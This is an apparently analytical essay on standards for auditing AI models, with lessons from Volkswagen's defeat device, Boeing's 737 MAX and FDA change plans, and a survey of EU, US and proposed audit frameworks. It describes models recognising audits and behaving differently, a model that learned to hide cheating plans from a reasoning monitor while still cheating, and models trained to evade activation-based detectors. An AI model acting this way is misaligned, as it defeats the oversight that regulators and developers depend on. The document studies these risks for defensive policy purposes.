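Seven evaluation assurance levels, EAL1 to EAL7, set how thoroughly the laboratory must examine a product. At EAL2, the laboratory tests the product and examines a basic description of its design. At EAL4, it also examines source code, and EAL7 requires formal mathematical methods. The level therefore determines much of the access the laboratory needs, and it would be useful for levels in an AI standard to do the same.

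A high assurance level doesn't make a product secure against every threat. Microsoft's Windows 2000 earned an EAL4 certificate in 2002 against a profile that assumed users weren't hostile and that attacks would be inadvertent or casual. Even if the certificate was correct, it gave companies little evidence about how the product would fare against a determined attacker. An AI developer that chose which flaws the auditor looks for could get a certificate that provides equally little evidence, so the regulator should write the profile.

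The maker usually chooses and pays the laboratory, but must pick one whose competence an accreditation body has checked. A national certification body supervises the evaluation and issues the certificate. Around 30 countries recognize each other's certificates, so a maker doesn't have to repeat the evaluation in each of them.

Since 2014, that recognition has generally stopped at EAL2, except that it extends to EAL4 for products evaluated against profiles that international technical groups have agreed on. Before then, it extended to EAL4 for any product. The countries wanted results that different laboratories could reproduce, which is easier when a profile spells out what evaluators must do. Circuit analysts can draw contradictory conclusions from the same small model, so countries would probably need similarly detailed instructions before they trusted each other's mechanistic audits.

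### Agreeing on updates before they happen

A Common Criteria certificate covers a particular version of a product. If the maker changes the product, someone has to decide whether the old evidence still holds. The same problem arises for aircraft software certified under DO-178C, so manufacturers analyse the impact of each change and repeat the affected tests. This becomes slow when a product changes often, as many AI products do.

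The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices in the United States, lets manufacturers agree on some updates with it in advance. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends that the plan describe the planned changes, explain how the manufacturer will develop, test and release them, and assess their impact. The FDA reviews the plan together with the original device, and the manufacturer can then make the listed changes without a new application.

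Suppose a device looks for strokes on brain scans. Its plan might let the manufacturer retrain it on scans from new machines, provided that it still detects at least 90% of strokes and doesn't raise more false alarms than before. If a retrained version fails either condition, the manufacturer can't release it under the plan. Recommending treatment as well would be a new use, so the manufacturer would need to submit a new application.

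The old test results expire, but the FDA has already approved the test that will produce new ones. AI regulators could likewise approve retesting plans for interpretability tools in advance. Duan found that probes often decay after fine-tuning but rarely after quantization, so a plan might require a spot check after quantization, a full retest of every probe after fine-tuning, and a new audit for a new base model.

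A plan should also limit how often a developer can try again. Suppose a retrained stroke detector really catches 88% of strokes, and the test set has 200 of them. It would reach the 90% target by luck a little more than one time in five. If a manufacturer tested five equally poor versions on separate sets, there would be about a 70% chance that at least one passed. The regulator should therefore see the failed attempts too.

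### Volkswagen's cars recognized the test

A specialist quoted in Autonomy Global's *Certifying the Future* would judge each aircraft feature by its behaviour and its effect on safety, whatever technology is inside. This is reasonable as long as the product behaves the same way in use as it does in testing, which Volkswagen's diesel cars did not.

In its notice of violation of 18 September 2015, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) described how the engine software detected emissions tests. Official tests took place on rollers in a laboratory, where a car followed a published pattern of speeds. The software tracked steering wheel position, speed, air pressure and how long the engine had been running. When these matched the test, it ran the emission controls fully. On the road, it switched to a setting that made the controls less effective, and nitrogen oxide emissions rose to 10 to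 40 times the permitted level. The notice covered about 482,000 cars.

Researchers at West Virginia University had exposed the discrepancy without seeing any of the software. They drove three diesel cars on ordinary roads with portable measuring equipment on board, and the two Volkswagens emitted far more than the limit. Volkswagen blamed technical problems and recalled cars for a software update, but California's regulator retested them and still found high emissions. The company admitted the deception only after the EPA and California refused to approve its next diesel models.

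US law had already banned such software and required manufacturers to disclose anything that weakened the emission controls. The main change was to testing. A week after its notice, the EPA told manufacturers it would add tests under other driving conditions to look for such devices. The European Union had been preparing road tests before the scandal, and from September 2017 it required new car models to meet a binding limit in those tests. It also required manufacturers to describe and justify any strategy that changes the emission controls. A 2018 regulation let the European Commission test cars already on the market and fine manufacturers up to €30,000 per car.

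A language model that can tell when it is being tested could pass an audit in the same way. Auditors can copy the road tests by using records of ordinary use and prompts that resemble it. The disclosure rule is less useful for AI, because Volkswagen's engineers knew what they had written, whereas a model can learn to recognize tests without its developer intending or noticing it.

### Boeing checked its own assumptions

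The FAA doesn't have enough staff to check every part of an airliner, so it authorizes some of the manufacturer's employees to make checks on its behalf. Boeing's employees did much of this work for the 737 MAX. Two of the aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people.

Both crashes involved MCAS, software that pushed the aircraft's nose down when a sensor indicated it was too high. It used only one of the aircraft's two sensors. On both flights that sensor gave false readings, and MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down while the pilots tried to raise it.

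During development of the 737 MAX, Boeing increased how far MCAS could move the tail's stabilizer in one activation from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees. The company classified an unintended activation in normal flight as "major", two steps below "catastrophic", because it assumed that pilots would recognize the problem and respond within seconds. The rules allow major failures to be 10,000 times as frequent as catastrophic ones. In 2019, the US National Transportation Safety Board found that Boeing's simulator tests had left out the other alarms that a faulty sensor would set off at the same time.

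The FAA was poorly placed to catch the mistake. The Department of Transportation's inspector general reported in 2020 that Boeing had presented MCAS as a modification of an existing system, and that key FAA engineers didn't know Boeing had made it more powerful. A congressional committee cited a Boeing survey the same year in its own report, in which 39% of respondents who did checks for the FAA had perceived potential undue pressure.

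MCAS did what Boeing had specified, so even perfect testing of its code against its requirements would not have prevented the crashes. The mistake was an assumption that determined how much checking the system received.

In December 2020, Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. The FAA must now approve each manufacturer employee who acts on its behalf. It can't delegate certain critical findings until it has reviewed the assumptions about how people will respond. Manufacturers must disclose details of systems that can act on the aircraft without a pilot's command, and their managers may not interfere with employees doing the FAA's work.

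An AI regulator that lets developers run their own interpretability tools would face a similar risk. Suppose an auditor accepts a weak deception probe because the developer says its agent can only suggest code. If the developer later lets the agent run code on its servers, the probe's misses become much more dangerous, even though the model and the probe have not changed. The auditor should therefore check what the agent can do, and the developer should have to report when that changes.

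### The missing knowledge of failure

Standard forms, accredited laboratories, surprise tests in ordinary use, tools qualified for a stated use and agreed plans for updates could all work for AI without a complete theory of how models compute. But an AI regulator can't copy the knowledge aviation engineers use to work out which tests to ask for and what a good result rules out.

The FAA could write a list of tests for a new kind of engine because engineers know the main ways a spinning machine fails. They can also calculate how failures combine. If two independent sensors each fail once in 100,000 hours, both will fail in the same hour about once in 10 billion hours. Nobody can do this calculation for a language model, because its components have no known failure rates and the errors of two probes may not be independent.

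Severity levels would only partly carry over to AI models. Aviation engineers assign a level to a function, such as recommending an altitude, and can say what happens if that function fails. A general chatbot might write a poem for one user and control a company's servers for another. A regulator could set a level for each use, with stricter checks for an agent that can change its developer's security systems than for one that summarizes documents. But many uses appear only after the audit.

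Research on assurance hasn't closed this gap even in aviation. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026) calls for new standards and better ways to handle uncertainty in models. It also examines run-time assurance, which monitors a system during use and can hand control to a simpler backup. An aircraft can often fall back on conventional software or a pilot. An AI company could cut off an agent's access when a monitor raises an alarm. This would limit the harm from flaws that the audit missed, if the monitor detects them.

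## What current rules and proposed standards ask auditors to examine

None of the main AI laws in force in the European Union or the United States requires an auditor to examine a model's activations. Most require developers to publish or file safety documents, and a few require an outside audit but leave the method open. An EU code of practice comes closest to specifying a mechanistic audit, but developers can choose whether to sign it.

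### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, has separate rules for high-risk systems, such as software that scores loan applicants, and general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots.

Annex IV of the Act requires the maker of a high-risk system to include in its technical documentation "the general logic of the AI system and of the algorithms", the main design choices, the training data, and the tests and metrics for accuracy and robustness. A maker could cover all of this with a description of the architecture and a set of test results. Annex IV doesn't mention activations or circuits, so filing circuit findings like Mahale's would be voluntary, and few of those findings would meet Mahale's own test for being stable enough to file.

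Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation when a high-risk system contributes to a decision that seriously affects them. The company that used the system must explain what role it played and the main elements of the decision. A bank that rejects a loan application, for example, might explain that the system gave the applicant a low score, mainly because of missed payments, and that an employee followed the score. The bank could test how much the missed payments mattered by changing them in the application and seeing how the score changed, without looking inside the model.

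Most of these rules don't apply yet. In 2026, the EU postponed the main obligations for high-risk systems, including the documentation requirements, from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For systems built into regulated products such as lifts, the new date is 2 August 2028. The EU did not postpone Article 86 itself, but the article relies on the postponed definition of a high-risk system, so people may also have to wait for their explanations.

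One provision of the EU AI Act, in Annex VII, allows white-box access to a model. A small group of high-risk systems, mainly biometric ones, may need approval from an outside examiner called a notified body. The examiner can get access to the trained model and its relevant parameters if every other reasonable way of checking has proved insufficient. The Act doesn't specify what the examiner should do with that access.

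Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them with "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". This has applied since August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce it a year later. The Act doesn't name any tools, though its wording suggests that developers must use common ones.

The Commission can also evaluate a general-purpose model itself, or appoint independent experts to do it. Article 92 lets it request access through an interface or by other technical means, including source code. This wording is probably broad enough to cover activations.

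European standards bodies have not filled in the details. CEN and CENELEC, which are drafting standards to support the Act, have concentrated on high-risk systems. The draft on quality management that they released for public comment in October 2025 covers how a company organizes its work, not how to examine a model's computation. The shortage of finished standards was one of the Commission's main reasons for proposing the delay.

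### The general-purpose Code of Practice

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives developers a way to show that they comply with Article 55. Appendix 3 of its safety chapter sets three conditions for a rigorous evaluation. The result must reflect the model and not a quirk of the test (internal validity), hold outside the test (external validity), and be reproducible by others.

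These conditions would be hard for interpretability tools to meet. A deception probe that works on one kind of lie but fails on another has poor external validity. If two analysts follow different published settings and find contradictory circuits, the method has a reproducibility problem.

Under Appendix 3, evaluators should also receive adequate access to the model, including, as appropriate, its activations, gradients and logits, and the version with the fewest safeguards. This is the clearest reference to model internals in any of the official texts. But because of the words "as appropriate", a developer could decide that activations aren't needed to test whether a model can help build a weapon, and let evaluators only send prompts and read the answers.

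Signatories must normally bring in independent outside evaluators. They can skip this if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if they searched and couldn't find anyone qualified. The second exception could matter for mechanistic audits, because few people outside the leading companies have examined a frontier model's activations.

The Code sets parts of the procedure and encourages access, but leaves the choice of tool open. It lists planted-behaviour models as a possible evaluation method but doesn't set a detection rate. Meta declined to sign the Code, so it must show in other ways that it complies with Article 55, and its evidence may be hard to compare with that of the companies that signed.

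### State laws in the United States

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework that describes, among other things, how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. Before releasing a new model, they must also report to what extent outside evaluators were involved. A developer that involved none could comply by saying so. Like SB 53, New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires only disclosure, through published safety plans and incident reports.

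Three states went further in 2026, according to the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*. The coalition campaigns for such laws and gave lawmakers input on those in Illinois and California.

- Illinois's SB 315 requires frontier developers to commission an independent audit every year. It also has rules on who can see the results, how long to keep them and what to publish.
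- California's SB 813 asks a state agency to convene working groups that will set standards and procedures for auditors. A companion law, AB 1405, creates a register of AI auditors and bans anyone who isn't on it from offering audits.
- Virginia's HB 797 directs a legislative commission to recommend how the state should license auditors. Legislators could consider a bill in early 2027.

The Transparency Coalition compares these auditors to accounting firms and describes their job as checking safety protocols and legal compliance. An auditor can do much of that without examining a model. If a developer's framework promises to test every model for sabotage before release, the auditor can check the test records and the release dates. But the auditor might need the model's activations to judge whether the test would have caught sabotage.

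The state laws currently specify who may audit and how often, but not what counts as a good audit. California's working groups probably have the best opportunity to address this, because they will write the procedures. For instance, they could require auditors who rely on a probe to report how it performed on models with planted behaviours.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Donald Trump and six companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*).

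*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers. First, the company sets up controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use. An internal team then checks that the controls work, and an independent external auditor or evaluator assesses them again. Finally, an independent committee of the board receives reports from everyone involved and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

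The original text had no deadlines, but in December the companies agreed to the dates below. The dates come from a White House statement, as reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). The statement lists SpaceX in place of xAI.

| Date | What each company should have done |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Formed an internal team to monitor model safety |
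| 31 December 2026 | Hired an external auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Announced a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Put minimum internal standards for those controls in place |
| 31 January 2027 | Aimed to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance |

A company must hire an auditor a month before it needs minimum standards for the controls the auditor will assess, which is awkward for the auditor. Each company also sets its own minimum, so an auditor could find that two companies both meet their standards even though one standard is far weaker. Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

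The accord also leaves the method open. The auditor assesses the company's controls, which may or may not involve model internals. Suppose one company monitors its agents with a deception probe, and another has a second AI model read their transcripts. The first company's auditor needs activations and test cases to find out whether the probe works, while the second company's auditor can work from transcripts alone. Both companies would have kept the same promise, so a developer could avoid a mechanistic audit by not using mechanistic controls.

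Auditor independence is another gap. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the accord doesn't define who is qualified to audit, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. A firm could help design a company's controls and then audit them. Desai wants minimum qualifications, disclosure of commercial ties and independent review of auditors' work. Desai's firm sells accredited AI audits and would gain from such rules, but the objection is sound. The Boeing case showed the danger of letting a company have too much influence over the people who check its work.

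Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that nobody has announced a way to enforce the accord. Trump called it "morally binding", praised the companies' self-policing, and told reporters that "it's very hard to have somebody to come out and get into these models". The companies also agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices. These meetings could produce a common audit method fairly quickly, but the companies being audited would write it.

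Several bills in Congress would create a federal regulator that could evaluate frontier models and block dangerous ones. None has become law, and Duball reports that Trump still opposes federal legislation.

Anthropic's offer to give outside evaluators the same access as employees goes further than the accord. Under chief executive Dario Amodei's plan, evaluators would work inside the company and could publish their findings, though Anthropic could remove sensitive information. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* includes two critics of the plan. Lilian Edwards, an emeritus professor of law at Newcastle University, expects "cultural capture", in which evaluators come to see things the company's way. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited about 30 AI companies, thinks the right to remove information defeats the purpose. Chiodo also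 doubts that documents and data are enough, arguing that an auditor given a million documents gets no more done than one given none, and thinks auditors mainly need access to the company's people.

Chiodo's point applies to activations too. A frontier model can produce billions of them in a day, and an auditor could waste most of a short audit finding out which layer the developer's researchers look at, or which probes they have already tried and abandoned.

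### Four levels of assurance

Researchers have proposed more detailed standards than lawmakers have. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), whose many contributors include staff of METR and Apollo Research, proposes the most comprehensive one. It defines four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much confidence to place in an audit.

| Level | Duration | Typical access to the model | Work on internals | Rough cost |
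|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months | Prompts, answers, written reasoning, logits | None | $300,000–$600,000 |
| AAL-2 | Months | Grey-box access to key systems | Used to investigate sandbagging and similar behaviour | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3 | Several years | White-box access to all models | Comprehensive interpretability research | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4 | Continuous | As AAL-3, plus inspection of weights and deployment settings | No further methods listed | Several million dollars a year |

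An auditor at AAL-1 relies heavily on what the company reports and can detect only fairly obvious problems. A typical conclusion would be that a three-week test found no evidence that the model reliably helps with new kinds of cyberattack. At AAL-2, the auditor repeats some of the company's own tests and checks that the audited model is the one customers use. At AAL-3, the auditor can examine any system or decision and monitors the company continuously. An AAL-4 audit should remain reliable even if the company actively tries to deceive its auditors. This level might be necessary to verify a treaty between the United States and China.

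Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI, with AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January 2026, they thought AAL-2 would be feasible by the middle of the year and AAL-3 possibly by early 2027, if large investments began soon. The level at which interpretability becomes a regular part of the audit was therefore not yet feasible in their view, and their recommended minimum doesn't include activations.

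Testing every latent in a dictionary for one model with 27 billion parameters could cost about $1 million at the price in the Boltz-1 study, though the cost estimates are very uncertain. That would use up the whole budget of a basic AAL-2 audit, so an auditor at that level would have to use probes and a small selection of latents instead.

The levels specify the auditor's access and independence, the audit's duration, and a standard outline for the process. Brundage and colleagues deliberately leave the specific methods to the auditor, who should also choose the metrics instead of accepting the company's. They set no minimum performance for the tools, so an auditor could reach AAL-3 with a deception probe that misses half of all lies.

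The levels are easy to misread because they mostly measure how little the auditor has to take the company's word for, not how well anyone can detect deception by the model. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that even an AAL-3 audit can miss unknown weaknesses in the industry's best alignment techniques, yet they describe its conclusions as "highly likely to be true". That description is reasonable for a conclusion such as "the company ran no secret training runs", but it goes beyond the evidence for "the model has no hidden goal", since the white-box tools on AuditBench did worse than some prompting methods even with full access.

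If a report gave the auditor's results on planted flaws alongside "AAL-3", readers would know how much access the auditor had and how well they could detect flaws.

### Audit cards and training runs

Another proposal, *Audit Cards* (2025) by Staufer, Yang and colleagues, would standardize the audit report but not the audit itself. It suggests that every evaluation come with a card stating who the auditors are, what they examined, how they did it, what access and resources they had, how they protected the process from interference, and who reviewed the work. Most of the existing evaluation reports the paper reviewed left out important details, such as conflicts of interest and the kind of access the evaluators had.

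An audit card standardizes only disclosure. For a mechanistic audit, it would have to be quite detailed to be useful, because a second auditor couldn't repeat the work from a statement like "We used probes." A card could also list the settings the auditor tried and rejected, which would make it harder to choose settings after seeing the results.

Disclosure can begin immediately because nobody has to agree on the best method first. But a card can accurately describe a bad audit, so a regulator with a hundred cards could see that auditors use different tools and still not know which tools work.

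Apollo Research called in July 2026 for third parties to assess training runs. Such a requirement would specify when auditors examine a model and what they receive, but let them choose their tools. It could help mechanistic audits in particular, because the tools that Szablewski and colleagues tested generally worked best when they could compare the model with an earlier copy. Auditors who are present during training can ask the developer to save several copies, which may not be available afterward otherwise. They could also retest a probe on each copy to see whether the probe stops working at some point.

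### Guardrails for automated interpretability

Only one of the recent proposals is specifically about interpretability. In November 2026, Barez and colleagues proposed five layers of checks for automated interpretability, in which AI models describe latents or circuits and other AI models test the descriptions. They worry that one model can repeat the same mistake across millions of latents, and that the results will look more rigorous than they are.

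In the first layer, people check a random sample of the descriptions, for example 5%. The reviewers shouldn't know which descriptions come from the random sample and which an automated check has flagged. But a fixed percentage may be the wrong way to choose the sample size. The set of autoencoders for Qwen3.5-27B has 5.24 million latents, so a 5% sample would contain 262,000 and take about 4,400 hours to review at one minute each.

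A much smaller sample would do for estimating the overall error rate. The number of descriptions needed is about

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / m²

where p is the error rate and m the margin of error, at 95% confidence. In the worst case, where half the descriptions are wrong, a margin of three percentage points requires about 1,070 descriptions, however large the dictionary is.

But an auditor can learn little about the latents they care about most from either the average or a small random sample. If 50 of the 5.24 million latents concern deception, a random sample of 1,070 has only about a 1% chance of including any of them. Barez and colleagues recommend that people also investigate latents whose descriptions sound relevant to safety. This would catch most of the safety-relevant latents that are accurately described, but it could miss a deception latent with a harmless description.

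In the second layer, the system describes each latent several times, with different settings or different AI models, and sends inconsistent descriptions for review. It also tests some descriptions by intervening in the model. In the third layer, auditors attack the system itself, in a test that resembles an auditing game with the tool as the target. They build latents or mechanisms with misleading patterns of activity and check whether the system gives the description these were designed to produce.

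The fourth layer requires the system to report a confidence level for each finding and an estimated error rate on latents or mechanisms that people already understand. Today, an auditor could meet this requirement only for a fairly small set of known mechanisms, most of them in small models.

In the last layer, regulators should treat an automated description as a hypothesis until a human or causal check confirms it, and they should not rely on it outside the conditions in which it was tested. They should also require auditors to record the version of every tool and make the analysis reproducible. When a tool improves or the developer fine-tunes the model, regulators should have earlier findings re-evaluated.

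These guardrails set a procedure and require auditors to disclose error rates, but they don't specify a tool or the error rate at which a finding becomes unacceptable. A regulator who adopted them would learn how often the auditor's tool is wrong, which no rule in force requires an auditor to report.

### Whether to standardize now

The case for setting standards soon rests partly on comparability. Desai warns that two developers could both keep the accord's promise through assessments of very different rigour, and customers and regulators wouldn't know how much to trust either. Brundage and colleagues add that companies and governments need to invest before deeper audits become possible. They name standard methods and protection for trade secrets as the missing conditions for AAL-2. A developer has little reason to build a secure interface for white-box work if nobody requires one, and auditors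 can't gain experience with frontier models until such an interface exists. Lan and colleagues want shared guidelines for interpretability and think minimal guidelines can outlast particular tools.

The EU wrote the obligations for high-risk AI systems first and left much of the technical detail to standards bodies. It then postponed the obligations by more than a year because the standards weren't ready.

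However, early standards could commit auditors to immature methods. Krywko writes that no standard exists for a rigorous audit and that frontier systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them. Brundage and colleagues want audits to spread quickly, but they also warn that auditing could become a "checkbox exercise" or fall behind the industry. A regulator who had picked a tool in 2024 would probably have chosen sparse autoencoders, which performed worse than well-designed prompts on AuditBench two years later. By then, developers would have spent large sums on the autoencoders, and the firms that built them would have had a reason to defend the rule.

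Expiry dates can reduce this risk. Brundage and colleagues want audit findings to include their assumptions and lapse automatically when an important one stops being true. A standard could also lapse unless the regulator renewed it, so someone would have to check every year or two whether its methods still made sense.

The other objection is that developers may train their models to pass a published check. In *The Most Forbidden Technique*, Mowshowitz (2025) argues that developers should never train a model on the output of the methods they use to inspect it, because the model will learn to defeat the inspection. Baker and colleagues (2025) found evidence for this in an experiment at OpenAI. They penalized a model whenever its written reasoning revealed a plan to cheat on programming tasks, and the model learned to hide the plan and kept cheating. Researchers have also trained models to evade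 white-box detectors, so inspecting activations doesn't guarantee protection either.

A developer could get the same effect unintentionally, without training against the probe. Suppose a published probe misses 10% of deceptive models, and a company tests 20 versions of a model that are all deceptive. If the misses are independent, there is an 88% chance that at least one version passes, and the company would then release a version that passed.

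Publishing the details of an audit might also help a model recognize one. Krywko describes research by the non-profit lab Transluce, which gave frontier models the same tasks while changing who appeared to be asking. The models tended to be more cautious with people who seemed to work at AI companies, though the effects were small on average. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, says older models sometimes wrote in their reasoning that they recognized the person, but newer ones no longer do. Auditors therefore have another reason to examine activations, and regulators have a reason not to publish audit prompts.

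Brundage and colleagues want audit procedures to be transparent and reproducible wherever possible, but they also want the criteria protected against gaming. These aims conflict if "criteria" includes the test cases, because keeping those secret makes an audit less transparent and harder to reproduce. A regulator could publish the rules for building a test and keep only the flawed models and prompts secret. A developer could still prepare for the general kind of test, but preparing for the particular one would be harder.

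Both objections are much stronger against a fixed tool or a public set of tests than against rules on access and disclosure. An auditor's right to record activations doesn't become obsolete when a better probe appears, and a developer can't train a model to defeat a requirement to report false alarms. Developers will also need time to build secure ways of providing that access, so a regulator who waits for the tools to mature before asking for it would face a second delay.
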